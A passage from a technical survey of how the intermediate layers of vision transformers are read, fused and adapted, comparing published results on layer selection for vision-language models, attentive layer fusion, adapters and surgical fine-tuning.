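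Each model included a language model with 1.4 billion parameters. Training each one used 558,000 image–caption pairs and then 665,000 conversations about images. This took ten hours on four GPUs, so the 24 models needed about 960 GPU-hours. The table gives scores for some of the layers. The questions in TextVQA are about text in photographs, those in GQA are general questions about a scene, those in CV-Bench are about counting, position and distance, and those in POPE are about whether an object is present.

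| CLIP layer | TextVQA | GQA | CV-Bench | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.1 | 41.8 | 42.7 | 72.3 |
| 12 | 16.6 | 50.4 | 41.8 | 80.6 |
| 18 | 31.4 | 54.4 | 47.3 | 84.3 |
| 19 | 18.3 | 48.3 | 45.7 | 81.5 |
| 20 | 32.1 | 54.8 | 47.3 | 84.8 |
| 21 | 28.1 | 49.5 | 44.4 | 81.9 |
| 23 (usual choice) | 33.7 | 54.6 | 44.3 | 84.0 |
| 24 (last) | 30.6 | 53.6 | 46.7 | 83.7 |

Reading text depends on the late layers and works best just below the top. TextVQA scores are close to 8 in the first layers, start to rise at layer 12, peak at layer 23 and drop at layer 24. Perception Encoder also did far better on text questions at layer 47 than at layer 50.

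The evidence for shallower layers is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It comes mostly from CV-Bench, where layer 18 beats layer 23 by 3 points, and from counting and position questions in other benchmarks. Layer 23 is best on seven of the 14 scores that Chen and colleagues list, and the last layer is best on none. CV-Bench also separates the layers poorly, since even layer 1 scores 40.1.

The dips at layers 19 and 21 are a further reason for caution. On TextVQA, layer 19 scores more than 13 points below both of its neighbours. Each block only adds its output to the residual stream, so it would be strange for the features to get that much worse at one layer and recover at the next. An unstable training run could more easily explain the drop, but one run per layer is not enough to tell. If a bad run can lower the score by 13 points on one benchmark, a 3-point lead on another is not reliable.

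When Chen and colleagues enlarged the conversation data from 665,000 samples to 737,000 and then to one million, layer 18's lead on CV-Bench shrank from 3.0 points to 0.8 and then 0.6. They suggest that late layers still hold fine detail, but in a form that a projector needs more examples to extract. In the terms of the earlier section on probes, the information is less usable. But the added examples of text did not improve layer 3's score on TextVQA (8.1 before, 8.0 after). Layer 23 kept its advantage over layer 24 with language models of 2.7 and 7 billion parameters.

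### Choosing a layer without training

Training a separate model for each layer takes too much compute for most users. Liu, Yang and colleagues (*Seeing Before Answering*, 2026) looked for a measurement that could predict the best layer from unlabelled images. They used two trained video-language models: LLaVA-Video, which uses layer 26 of a 27-layer SigLIP network, and Video-LLaVA, which uses layer 23 of a 24-layer CLIP network. They fed other layers into each model's existing projector, without retraining it, and measured accuracy on seven benchmarks.

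Another layer beat the usual one in 13 of the 14 combinations of model and benchmark, but the best of two dozen layers will nearly always slightly outscore any one layer chosen in advance. The average gain was 1.2 points. On one benchmark of 500 questions, the gain was 1.5 points, less than the standard error of each score (about 2.2). It is more convincing that LLaVA-Video did better with the last layer than with the usual one on all five image benchmarks. This also goes against the idea that shallower layers are better, since the SigLIP network's best layer there was deeper than the usual choice.

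Their predictor, *visual dataset entropy*, is the matrix-based entropy of Skean and colleagues, applied to a set of images. For each layer, they take 100 images or videos from the task and average the tokens of each into one vector. They subtract the mean of the 100 vectors from each vector and scale the results to length 1. They then compute the 100 × 100 matrix of inner products and divide it by its trace. The score is the entropy of that matrix's eigenvalues, divided by $\log 100$ so that it lies between 0 and 1. They rank the layers by this score and propose the top three, which the user can test properly. The ranking needs no labels or generated answers.

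For LLaVA-Video, the first of the three proposed layers was the best layer on all seven benchmarks. For Video-LLaVA, the three proposed layers included the best one on two of the seven. The table compares Video-LLaVA's accuracy in percent, with the layer in brackets.

| Benchmark | Usual layer (23) | Best layer | Highest entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA (school science) | 59.6 | 59.6 (23) | 59.6 (23) |
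| POPE (is an object present?) | 79.8 | 80.5 (22) | 76.8 (19) |
| CV-Bench 2D (counting, relations) | 49.9 | 53.2 (20) | 49.9 (23) |
| CV-Bench 3D (depth, distance) | 57.3 | 58.8 (21) | 58.1 (20) |
| MMStar (general reasoning) | 32.4 | 33.0 (21) | 32.4 (23) |
| HD-EPIC action (first-person video) | 32.0 | 33.0 (22) | 31.5 (20) |
| HD-EPIC gaze (where the wearer looks) | 36.4 | 37.0 (21) | 26.5 (19) |

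Always using the layer with the highest entropy would do better than the usual layer on one benchmark but lose 10 points on gaze. Liu and colleagues therefore describe the score as a way to narrow the search before testing the candidates.

Even for that purpose, the entropy score does no better overall than always proposing the last three layers. That simpler rule would include the best layer on six of seven benchmarks for LLaVA-Video and three of seven for Video-LLaVA, which matches the entropy score's total of nine of fourteen. The correlations between entropy and accuracy on ScienceQA (0.85 and 0.63) are also weak evidence for the score, because both quantities mostly rise with depth, and anything else that rises with depth would correlate with accuracy too. The clearest evidence for the method is the gaze benchmark on LLaVA-Video, where it correctly moved its first choice down to layer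 23.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the best visual layer is the one where the distances between images most resemble the distances between the matching questions in the language model. After the projector, this similarity was almost equally low for every layer, so it could not be used to choose one. On LLaVA-Video, entropy worked less well when measured after the projector than before it, and the after-projector ranking placed the best layer in its top three on three of seven benchmarks.

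## Reading all layers at once instead of choosing one

A layer profile scores each layer separately, so it can show which layer is best for a task but not whether that layer holds everything useful in the others. If one layer's features distinguish aircraft that another's don't, a classifier that reads both layers should beat one that reads either alone. Ciernik and colleagues tested this by attaching a single small classifier to all the layers at once.

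### From joined layers to a learned query

The simplest way to read several layers is to join their vectors end to end and train one linear classifier on the result. In the DINOv2 evaluations, joining the last four CLS tokens worked better than reading a single layer. Head2Toe (Evci and colleagues, 2022) connected a linear classifier to every intermediate node of a network. *Visual Query Tuning* (Tu, Mai and Chao, 2023) trained query tokens to read from the intermediate layers. *Attentive Multi-Layer Fusion for Vision Transformers* (Ciernik, Morik and colleagues, ICML 2026) cites all three as precedents.

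Joining the features from every layer requires a larger classifier as networks get deeper. With each layer's CLS token and patch average, the classifier has 18,432 inputs for ViT-B and 49,152 for ViT-L. Aircraft has far fewer training images than either number, so only the penalty on its weights stops the classifier from memorising them.

Attentive Layer Fusion (ALF) weights the layers' vectors instead of joining them. From each layer $\ell$ it takes two vectors, read after the block's second normalization (LN2):

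$$h^{(\ell)}_{\text{CLS}} = z^{(\ell)}_0, \qquad h^{(\ell)}_{\text{AP}} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P} z^{(\ell)}_i,$$

where $z_0$ is the CLS token, $z_1, \dots, z_P$ are the patch tokens, and AP stands for "average-pooled". With $L$ layers, these vectors form the $2L$ rows of a matrix $H$. ViT-B gives 24 rows, about an eighth as many vectors as one layer has tokens. Each attention head $m$ then computes

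$$o_m = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(QW_Q^{(m)})(HW_K^{(m)})^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right) HW_V^{(m)},$$

where $Q$ is a learned query, the same for every image, and $d_h$ is the number of values each head returns. A linear map combines the outputs of the heads, and a linear classifier makes the prediction.

This is the same operation as in the InCA adapter, but over layers instead of patches. Again, each head's query and matrices reduce to one direction, and a row gets a large weight if it points that way. The formula doesn't include a row's layer number, so shuffling the rows would not change the output. A head can favour layer 7 only if layer 7's vectors differ from the other layers' vectors.

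In a trial with DINOv2, accuracy was highest with as many heads as rows. This may be because each head can then specialise in one row, which gives every layer its own small linear map, as joining does. For ViT-B, each of the 24 heads returns 64 numbers.

The number of trainable parameters does not depend on the number of layers. With 100 classes, it is 4.8 million for ViT-B and 8.5 million for ViT-L. The ICML presentation gives this number as below 5% of the backbone's parameters, which is right for ViT-L (2.8%) but slightly too low for ViT-S and ViT-B (about 5.5%).

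### Gains on 20 datasets

Ciernik and colleagues tested nine frozen networks, three each from the supervised ViT, DINOv2 and CLIP families, on 20 classification datasets. They chose the training settings using a fifth of the training data and measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the per-class accuracies. ALF scored 5.54 points higher on average than the baseline, a linear probe on the last layer's CLS token.

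The gain from ALF varies widely between datasets. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, the baseline got 56.1% and ALF added 27.3 points. On Pets, the baseline got 94.0% and ALF added 0.3 points, less than the variation between the nine networks. ALF removed 62% of the baseline's errors on SVHN but only 5% on Pets, so the baseline's greater room for improvement on SVHN doesn't account for the contrast.

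Unlike ALF, the baseline reads only one layer, does not use the patches, and has no attention. Ciernik and colleagues also ran versions with only some of these differences. The table gives each reader's gain over the baseline in points, averaged over the nine networks. The last column is the average over all 20 datasets.

| Reader | SVHN | GTSRB (traffic signs) | Aircraft | EuroSAT | PCAM (tissue samples) | Pets | All 20 |
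|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer, CLS and patch average, attention | 7.4 | 4.7 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 0.1 | 1.8 |
| Last layer, all tokens, attention | 30.3 | 18.0 | 9.3 | 3.4 | 5.0 | −0.2 | 5.3 |
| All layers, joined, linear | 24.4 | 8.8 | −1.6 | 4.1 | 5.3 | −2.0 | 3.8 |
| All layers, ALF | 27.3 | 13.5 | 6.4 | 4.4 | 2.9 | 0.3 | 5.5 |

The difference between the first row and the last is the fairest measure of what the earlier layers add, because both rows use the same kind of attention on the same kinds of vector and differ only in the number of layers. By this measure, the earlier layers contribute 3.7 of the 5.5 points. The other 1.8 come from adding the patch average and the attention module at the last layer.

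Joining all the layers worked well on some tasks and lowered accuracy on others. On Aircraft it lost 1.6 points on average, with a standard deviation of 5.0 across the networks, and on Pets it lost 2.0. Both datasets have a few thousand training images, far fewer than the classifier has inputs. On SVHN, whose training set is much larger, joining came within 3 points of ALF. So the poor results probably come more from fitting a very wide classifier to little data than from what the layers hold.

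ALF can overfit too. On PCAM, where a small region of tissue determines the label, it did worse than joining, and its training accuracy was well above its test accuracy. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that averaging the patches dilutes the signal from that region, and that the probe then learns noise from the intermediate layers.

### When the last layer's patches are enough

Attending to all the last layer's tokens gained 5.3 points on average, almost as much as ALF. The last layer's tokens gained more than ALF on six of the 20 datasets: SVHN, GTSRB, Aircraft, Stanford Cars, PCAM and DMLab (where the labels are distances in a 3D game). ALF gained more on the other 14, usually by a smaller margin. The median gain was 4.2 points for ALF and 1.8 for the last layer's tokens.

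On SVHN, adding earlier layers to the last layer's two summary vectors, the CLS token and the patch average, gained about 20 points, but using the last layer's own patches gained slightly more. The last layer therefore still holds information about the digits that its summary vectors lose. Adding summaries of earlier layers is one way to recover it.

Diabetic Retinopathy, a dataset of eye photographs, is better evidence that information is lost with depth. ALF gained 6.9 points there, while the method that reads only the last layer's tokens gained 1.9. On Country-211, where the task is to identify the country in which a photograph was taken, ALF gained 5.0 points and the last-layer method lost 0.8. Part of ALF's advantage may come from tuning, because Ciernik and colleagues tried seven strengths of weight decay (a penalty on large weights) for ALF but used a single published value for the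 last-layer method.

The cleanest comparison uses a hybrid that attends to all the tokens of layers 3, 6, 9 and 12 together (788 tokens in most of the Base networks). On four datasets, it did better than both ALF and attention over the last layer's tokens alone. The hybrid and the last-layer method both use every patch, so averaging can't explain the difference between them. The earlier layers provided information that the method could not get from the last layer. The improvement was modest on CIFAR-100 and EuroSAT but large on GTSRB, and it was also large for MAE.

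The results only partly support the ICML presentation's conclusion that satellite and medical images benefit most from fusing layers. Accuracy on the four satellite and medical datasets rose by 4.8 points on average, compared with 5.5 across all datasets, and most of the largest gains were on digits, traffic signs, game scenes and facial expressions. The conclusion does hold for satellite images when the benefit is measured as the share of errors removed. ALF removed 72% of the errors on EuroSAT, more than on any other dataset, and 55% on RESISC45, another set of aerial photographs. It removed only 13% to 16% on the two medical datasets, less than on CIFAR-100.

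Results were broadly similar across network sizes, though CLIP's smaller networks gained more than its large one, DINOv2's larger networks gained more than its smaller ones, and the supervised ViTs gained most at the Base size. ALF came close to full fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 and EuroSAT in about a thirty-sixth of the training time, but fell 7 to 15 points short on GTSRB.

### CLS tokens, averaged patches and the attention weights

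Ciernik and colleagues plotted the weights ALF gives each row, averaged over heads and images, for each dataset. The CLS tokens of early layers got little weight, as expected, since the CLS token starts out the same for every image. The patch averages got weight across a much wider range of layers. For tasks close to the pretraining data, such as CIFAR and Pets, the weight was concentrated on the CLS tokens and patch averages of the last layers. For EuroSAT and FER2013 (facial expressions), it was concentrated on the patch averages of the middle layers.

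ALF improved on the baseline for most datasets when trained on CLS tokens alone. When it was trained on patch averages alone, the results varied much more, with large gains on SVHN and GTSRB and losses on Aircraft and Pets. Training on both worked best overall.

The weights are only indirect evidence of where a task's information sits, although a workshop paper on the method, *Revealing Task-Dependent Layer Relevance via Attentive Multi-Layer Fusion*, presents ALF as a tool for investigating this. Each weight is a step in the probe's calculation, and for several reasons it may not reflect the information its layer holds.

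If layers 6 to 10 had the same patch average, the softmax would give all five the same weight, and the heatmap would show a band five layers wide, although any one of them would hold all the information in the band. Neighbouring layers of a vision transformer are not identical, but they share much of their information because each block only adds to what it received. A wide band may therefore mean that different layers hold different things, or that several layers hold the same thing.

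A row's contribution also depends on $W_V$, which can shrink a heavily weighted row almost to nothing. Because the weights must sum to one, a head that responds to a particular feature still has to put its weight somewhere when that feature is absent. Ciernik and colleagues scaled every vector to the same length before training, because longer vectors would otherwise tend to have more influence. *FocusViT* (Ali, Raza and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that methods for explaining a vision transformer's predictions often mislead when they assume that attention directly reflects importance.

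When Ciernik and colleagues trained a separate linear probe on each layer, accuracy on EuroSAT peaked at layers 6 to 8, in the same middle region where ALF's weight was concentrated. This agreement makes the EuroSAT heatmap more believable. Without such a check, the heatmap shows only which layers one trained probe used. To learn which layers a task needs, an experimenter would have to remove layers, retrain the probe and measure how much accuracy drops. Ciernik and colleagues did this coarsely, comparing probes that used the last layer alone, the middle and last layers, one layer from each quarter of the network, and all layers. Accuracy was highest with all layers.

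### Does low similarity mean different information?

Ciernik and colleagues conclude that the layers complement one another, partly because early and middle layers look very different from the last one. They measured this with *centered kernel alignment* (CKA). For a set of images, let $K_\ell$ be the matrix whose entry for each pair of images is large when the pair's vectors at layer $\ell$ are close. After subtracting the row and column averages to get $\tilde K_\ell$, the similarity between layer $\ell$ and the last layer $L$ is

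$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\langle \tilde K_\ell, \tilde K_L\rangle}{\lVert \tilde K_\ell\rVert\,\lVert \tilde K_L\rVert},$$

which is 1 when both layers arrange the images in the same way. They computed it for four Base networks (CLIP, DINOv2, supervised ViT and MAE) on four datasets. Similarity to the last layer rose quickly only in the later layers, while the accuracy of the per-layer probes often rose most in the early or middle ones. Some layers with low similarity were as accurate as the last layer, or more so.

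Two layers can have low CKA and still be redundant, in the sense that they hold the same usable information. Stretching one direction of a layer's vectors tenfold changes the distances between images, so CKA can fall sharply. But a linear probe without a weight penalty can do exactly as well as before by rescaling its weight on that direction. Equal accuracy doesn't show that two layers are redundant either, because two layers at 80% may fail on different images.

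A more direct result comes from comparing ALF with the best single layer. Ciernik and colleagues trained an attentive probe on all the tokens of each layer in turn. ALF often beat even the best of these probes, although it saw only two vectors per layer. The exceptions were GTSRB, where single-layer accuracy peaked in the shallow layers, and MAE. Since ALF usually did better with less detail from each layer, the other layers seem to hold useful information that the best layer lacks.

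### Errors that other layers correct

Di Salvo, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Vertical Fusion*, examined the same question image by image and gave nearly the opposite explanation. They trained a small MLP on the CLS token of each of the 12 layers of a DINOv2 ViT-B, for 16 datasets. They then took the images that the last layer's probe got wrong and counted how many at least one earlier probe got right. If $a$ is the last layer's accuracy in percent, and $a^{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy when an image counts as correct if any layer gets it right, then

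$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{a^{\text{oracle}} - a}{100 - a}.$$

The rate ranged from 18% on ImageNet to 76% on MNIST (handwritten digits) and STL-10 (object photographs). It was 39% on Aircraft.

These rates should be compared with chance, because a correct prediction from any of the eleven earlier layers counts as a recovery. If each layer's prediction were a random guess among $K$ classes, at least one would be right on a fraction $1 - (1 - 1/K)^{11}$ of the images. With ten classes, that is 69%, and the four ten-class datasets had recovery rates from 67% to 76%. Trained probes don't guess at random, but a high rate on so few classes is weak evidence of what the layers hold. The Aircraft and ImageNet results are more meaningful, because random guessing would recover 10% on Aircraft's 100 variants and about 1% on ImageNet.

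Di Salvo and colleagues attribute the recoveries to redundancy, based on two correlations across the 16 datasets. The recovery rate was higher where the corrections were spread evenly over many layers (a correlation of 0.87). It was lower where the layers disagreed more, measured by the angle between two layers' class scores on images that both misclassified (−0.77). They conclude that the layers carry slightly different versions of one shared signal, unlike an ensemble of different models, and that combining these versions suppresses what is peculiar to each layer.

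The number of classes could produce both correlations even without redundancy. All five datasets with ten or fewer classes have recovery rates of at least 67%, and none of the other eleven exceeds 58%. With few classes, an early layer often corrects an error by luck, which spreads the corrections over depth. With two classes, as in PCAM, two probes that are both wrong must have predicted the same class, so their scores point in similar directions whatever the layers contain. A correlation that held among datasets with similar numbers of classes would be more persuasive.

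Combining predictions gives better evidence that the layers are redundant. A learned weighting of the 12 layers' predictions beat the best single layer by only 0.4 points on nine datasets. The same method gained 1.7 points on those datasets when applied to the last layers of three different networks (DINOv2, CLIP and a supervised ViT). By this test, layers of one network make much more similar mistakes than different networks do.

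### Combining features instead of predictions

Combining the layers' features worked better than combining their predictions. Di Salvo and colleagues' method, VFusion, joins the CLS tokens of all 12 layers into one vector of 9,216 numbers, and a four-step MLP compresses it to 256. An added loss penalizes redundancy among those 256 numbers. VFusion averaged 91.4% accuracy over the 16 datasets, compared with 89.5% for the best layer and 93.7% for the oracle. The largest gains over the best layer were on GTSRB (72.1% to 79.3%) and Aircraft (72.6% to 79.6%). On Stanford Cars, VFusion scored 88.6% and the oracle 88.2%, so it must have correctly classified some images that every layer's probe got wrong.

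That result seems to favour complementarity, because no choice among the layers could have produced it. But VFusion also has a far larger reader. Its encoder has about 22 million parameters, a quarter as many as the backbone, while a single layer's probe for 100 classes has about 110,000. The small probes sometimes look like a weak baseline. On ImageNet, the best one reached 78.1%, while the plain linear probes of Ciernik and colleagues averaged 81.4% across nine networks, several of them weaker than a DINOv2 ViT-B. The single-layer MLP compresses each image into 128 numbers before separating 1,000 classes, which probably lowers its accuracy. Some of VFusion's 3.9-point gain on ImageNet therefore probably comes from the wider reader.

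A larger input alone is not enough, though. A *mixture of experts*, which sends each image to a few specialised subnetworks, took the same 9,216 numbers as input and averaged 89.6%, no better than the best single layer.

The gains also depend on the pretraining. VFusion gained up to 1.7 points over the best single layer on the supervised ViTs and more than 6 points on CLIP's ViT-B. Odonnat and colleagues found that choosing a better reading point removed the largest share of errors in the supervised ViTs. The two results are compatible, because one good layer may capture most of the useful information in a supervised ViT but less of it in CLIP. On five datasets with shifted test images, VFusion's average advantage over the best layer shrank to 0.8 points.

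Removing layers can help distinguish the two explanations, because which layers the reader gets should matter little if they are noisy copies of one signal, but losing particular layers should hurt if they hold different things. Di Salvo and colleagues retrained VFusion on the second half of the network (layers 6 to 12) and on every second layer (2, 4, ..., 12), for nine datasets with room to improve.

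| Layers read | Aircraft | GTSRB | Stanford Cars | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | Average of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 79.6 | 79.3 | 88.6 | 91.6 | 82.0 | 85.6 |
| 6 to 12 | 78.4 | 78.5 | 88.4 | 91.5 | 82.1 | 85.3 |
| Every second layer | 76.6 | 76.8 | 87.6 | 91.4 | 82.0 | 84.7 |

On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the choice of layers given to the reader made almost no difference, as expected if neighbouring layers are redundant. On Aircraft, skipping every second layer lowered accuracy by 3.0 points, more than twice the drop from removing the first five layers. Skipping keeps the same spread of depth but removes layers 7, 9 and 11, so neighbouring late layers can't be redundant for this task.

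Of the 3,333 test images in Aircraft, layer 11 classified 196 correctly that layers 10 and 12 both got wrong. Some of these images must lie so close to a class boundary that a different random start would have changed the answer. Training the same layer's probe twice and counting the images that only one of the two gets right would show how many of the 196 are due to layer 11 itself rather than to the random start.

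## Adapters inserted into the network, and whether fine-tuning creates new features

Every method described so far reads the network's activations, from one block or all of them, without changing them. An adapter inserted at a layer does change them, so a gain in accuracy shows that altering that layer helps the task. This can be true even if no probe could read anything useful from the layer.

### The adapter and its starting point

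Khazem (2026), in *AdapterTune*, puts a small trained module after every block of a frozen vision transformer. It replaces each token $h$ with

$$h' = h + W_{\text{up}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{down}} h + b_{\text{down}}) + b_{\text{up}}.$$

This has the same form as the text-model adapter described earlier, with constants added. Here $W_{\text{down}}$ shrinks the token from $d$ numbers to $r$, the adapter's *rank*, and $W_{\text{up}}$ expands the result back to $d$ after the nonlinear function $\sigma$. For ViT-B/16 with $r = 16$, one adapter has $2rd + r + d = 25{,}360$ trainable numbers. Twelve of them have about 304,000, or 0.35% of the backbone's 86 million. (Khazem's table lists 1.2 million, which does not match the paper's own formula.)

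Training starts with $W_{\text{up}}$ and $b_{\text{up}}$ at zero, so $h' = h$ and the network begins exactly as the pretrained one. Large random values would make the twelve modules add noise to the stream before the classifier had learned anything. The adapter can learn even though $W_{\text{up}}$ and $b_{\text{up}}$ start at zero, because the gradient for $W_{\text{up}}$ depends on $\sigma(W_{\text{down}} h)$, and $W_{\text{down}}$ starts with random values. If both matrices and the constants started at zero, $\sigma$ would output zero for every image and neither matrix would ever change.

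An adapter's output does not have to start at exactly zero. In *Adapters Strike Back*, Steitz and Roth (2024) got 76.0% average accuracy when both matrices began with very small random values and 75.5% when $W_{\text{up}}$ began at zero, with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3 points across runs.

Two other methods adapt a frozen network by training few parameters. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adds the product of two thin trained matrices to the attention weights. Visual prompt tuning, of which VPT-Deep is one version, leaves the weights unchanged and adds trained tokens to the image's tokens.

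Suppose someone swaps the red and blue channels of every photograph. An adapter placed right after the patch embedding could learn to undo most of the change, and the twelve frozen blocks would classify the photographs much as they did before the swap. Accuracy would rise sharply, even though a linear probe at the same place could recover very little about the class. The adapter's gain would therefore show where the input went wrong rather than where the network recognises objects.

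### Where to put the adapters

Sharma, Fantacci and colleagues (2023), in *Lossless Adaptation of Pretrained Vision Models for Robotic Manipulation*, trained simulated robot arms to imitate demonstrations, using frozen image networks as their eyes. In the hardest set of tasks, the robot stacks one oddly shaped object on another. They added adapters in three places:

- Bottom: one adapter at the patch embedding, or at the first convolution in a convolutional network.
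- Middle: in a ViT-B/16, adapters at the first two blocks, the middle two and the last two.
- Top: a two-layer network after the backbone, before the linear layer that outputs the robot's movement.

With a ViT-B/16, the robot succeeded in 18% of stacking attempts using frozen features and the top adapter, 49% using all the adapters, and 48% after full fine-tuning. The last two results are effectively tied, because the standard error with 200 attempts is about 3.5 points.

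Removing the top adapters almost halved success on all three architectures tested. But the top adapter sends nothing back into the network, so by the definitions used so far it is a reading adapter. The result therefore shows that a linear layer was too weak to read out what the task needed, much as linear probes were on Aircraft.

The bottom adapters are better evidence about inserted adapters. Adding only a bottom adapter nearly doubled stacking success compared with frozen features and the top adapter. In the two convolutional networks, the bottom adapter had about 500 and 6,900 parameters, against 600,000 for the top one, so size cannot explain the gain. Sharma and colleagues think the bottom adapter helps because the robot's images differ from the pretraining photographs. The robot's camera films a table from close up, with an arm in the way, while the photographs mostly show objects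 in the centre. The best results usually came from using all three kinds of adapter.

The experiment never tested reading features directly from an unchanged middle block. Perception Encoder's tracking and depth features were best well before its last layer, so using a middle block's features might have recovered some of the gain. Without that comparison, the robot results cannot show whether the adapters created new spatial features or preserved existing ones that the last blocks would have lost.

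Khazem compared adapters after every block with adapters after every second block, and accuracy differed by at most 0.1 points. The only test was a ViT-S on CIFAR-10, where accuracy was already about 97.6% and the sampling error on the 10,000 test images is 0.15 points. Half the adapters were enough for this easy task, but the result is weak evidence about harder ones.

Steitz and Roth compared four adapter positions inside each block of a supervised ViT-B/16, using rank-8 adapters throughout. They used VTAB, a benchmark of 19 tasks with 800 training images each. The tasks fall into three groups: natural photographs, specialised images such as satellite pictures, and *structured* tasks such as counting objects or judging distance, mostly in synthetic scenes.

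| Position | Where the adapter acts | Average of the three groups (%) | Structured tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre | On the stream between attention and the feedforward network | 75.3 | 57.5 |
| Intermediate | On the feedforward output, before it joins the stream | 75.1 | 57.2 |
| Parallel | Beside the feedforward network, with the same input | 75.6 | 57.7 |
| Post | On the stream after the whole block | 76.0 | 59.1 |

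The last position, which AdapterTune also uses, was best, mostly because it did better on the structured tasks. Steitz and Roth suggest that it is easier for an adapter to correct a frozen module's output than to adjust in advance for what the next module will do. The differences between positions are small compared with the effect of adapting the network at all. On the structured test sets, a linear classifier on the frozen network scored 29.6% and full fine-tuning scored 57.8%. The gap was much smaller on natural photographs (73.9% against 78.6%).

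### Retraining one part of the network

Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, trained a network on one dataset. Without adding any modules, they then froze all but one block and retrained that block on a small set of labelled images from a changed version of the dataset. Most of their networks were ResNets with three or four blocks and a final linear layer. The table compares retraining the best single part, chosen on held-out images, with retraining everything.

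| Dataset | What changed | Best part to retrain | No retraining (%) | All layers (%) | Best part (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Noise, blur and other corruption | First block | 52.6 | 79.9 | 82.8 |
| ImageNet-C | The same | First block | 18.2 | 50.7 | 51.6 |
| Living-17 | Subtypes within each class | Middle block | 80.7 | 92.8 | 93.2 |
| Entity-30 | The same | Middle block | 58.6 | 79.3 | 81.2 |
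| CIFAR-Flip | Class numbers reversed | Last layer | 0.0 | 85.9 | 93.8 |
| Waterbirds | Background no longer predicts the bird | Last layer | 31.7 | 88.0 | 89.9 |
| CelebA | Gender no longer predicts hair colour | Last layer | 27.8 | 82.2 | 86.2 |

The best part of the network to retrain depends on how the data have changed, from the first block for damaged pixels to the last layer for changed labels. Retraining only that part beats retraining the whole network by as little as 0.4 points on Living-17, a gap within the variation between runs. On CIFAR-10-C, the lead shrank as the number of labelled images grew, so part of the benefit comes from overfitting less.

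Two experiments retrained different layers of CLIP's ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. On Camelyon17, a set of medical images from different hospitals, retraining only the patch embedding gave 95.6%, compared with 92.3% for all layers and 87.5% for the last three blocks. On FMoW, a set of satellite photographs from different regions and years, retraining the last three blocks gave the best result, 44.9%, compared with 38.9% for all layers and 36.0% for the patch embedding. Lee and colleagues attribute the Camelyon17 result to differences in lighting between hospitals, which affect the pixels, and the FMoW result to differences in the shape and spacing of buildings.

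For corrupted CIFAR-10 images, then, the first of three blocks was the best one to change. The best layer to *read* was much later: Uselis and Oh's probes on the same dataset did best near the end of a ResNet-18, at the layer just before its final group of blocks. Lee and colleagues' theory explains how both can hold. Take a two-layer network $f(x) = v^\top \phi(Bx)$, and suppose that a corruption turns every input $x$ into $Ax$, where $A$ is an invertible matrix. (Some blurs and changes of brightness roughly fit this.) Replacing $B$ with $BA^{-1}$ gives

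$$v^\top \phi(BA^{-1}Ax) = v^\top \phi(Bx),$$

which is the original output, with $v$ unchanged. If $B$ stays frozen, a new $v$ has to work from $\phi(BAx)$, and they prove that in some cases no $v$ can. Training a new $v$ on the frozen hidden layer is exactly what a linear probe does. So a probe can fail at a layer even though a change before it would make the old classifier work perfectly.

They also deliberately damaged a ResNet-26 trained on CIFAR-10 by adding random noise to the weights of one part at a time. With noise in the first block, retraining that block restored accuracy to 92.5%, compared with 87.8% for retraining everything and 33.7% for retraining the last layer. With noise in the second or third block, retraining the damaged block again gave the highest accuracy, although for the third block it beat retraining everything by only 0.1 points. With noise in the last layer, retraining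 the third block did about as well as retraining the last layer (92.0% against 91.8%). In these tests, where the cause of the lost accuracy was known, retraining the damaged part was always the best choice or within 0.2 points of it.

In vision transformers, Odonnat, Chapel and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Transformer Finetuning Benefits from Non-Smooth Components*, compared kinds of module instead of depths. They fine-tuned one kind at a time in all twelve blocks of a supervised ViT-B, on eleven datasets. Average accuracy was 90.8% for attention, 90.7% for the widening linear map (FC1), 90.3% for the narrowing one (FC2), 89.9% for the second normalization and 89.8% for the first. They explain the order by *plasticity*, the average amount by which a module's output changes when its input changes:

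$$P(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\lVert f(x) - f(y)\rVert}{\lVert x - y\rVert}\right],$$

where $x$ comes from a pretraining image and $y$ from an image of the new task. Attention had the highest plasticity and the first normalization the lowest, in the same order as the accuracies. But attention and the two linear maps also have about 1,500 times as many parameters as a normalization, which could explain their lead without plasticity. Among the three large modules, the differences in accuracy are at most half a point.

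### Existing features or new ones

Dukler and colleagues proposed that fine-tuning mostly brings out features the pretrained network already has, rather than building new ones. Better performance after fine-tuning is consistent with either explanation, and so are the results of probes run before and after fine-tuning in the large study by Odonnat and colleagues.

CIFAR-Flip is the clearest case of a task that existing features can solve. Its images are unchanged and only the class numbers differ, so a new last layer is enough. Corrupted images need more than a new last layer, but retraining the early layers helped even with one labelled image per class. Ten images are too few to teach a network ten classes, so its knowledge of the classes must have come from the original training. However, Lee and colleagues had trained these networks on the same classes before the shift, which favours reuse.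 A network pretrained on ImageNet and moved to aircraft variants has not been trained on its target classes.

The normalization results are consistent with this. A normalization can only rescale and shift each of the 768 features. Tuning one kind across all twelve blocks trains 18,432 numbers, and on average it came within a point of tuning all the attention weights. In a separate test on sketches, averaged over several learning rates, tuning the normalizations reached 63% to 64% and tuning attention reached 69%. Turning features up or down therefore works well on many tasks but falls short on some. This evidence is only suggestive, because frozen blocks can compute new combinations when their inputs are rescaled.

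Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, looked for the features directly. A *sparse autoencoder* rewrites an activation $z$ as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, by minimizing

$$\lVert \hat z - z \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert s \rVert_1, \qquad s = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E^\top z), \quad \hat z = W_D^\top s.$$

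The second term pushes most entries of $s$ to zero, and each remaining entry tends to stand for something recognisable, such as a dog's nose or yellow flowers. They trained a dictionary of 49,152 entries on the output of block 11 of CLIP's ViT-B/16, then compared CLIP before and after prompt tuning. Most of the gain in accuracy came from new links between existing entries and the task's classes, rather than from additional entries that separate the classes.

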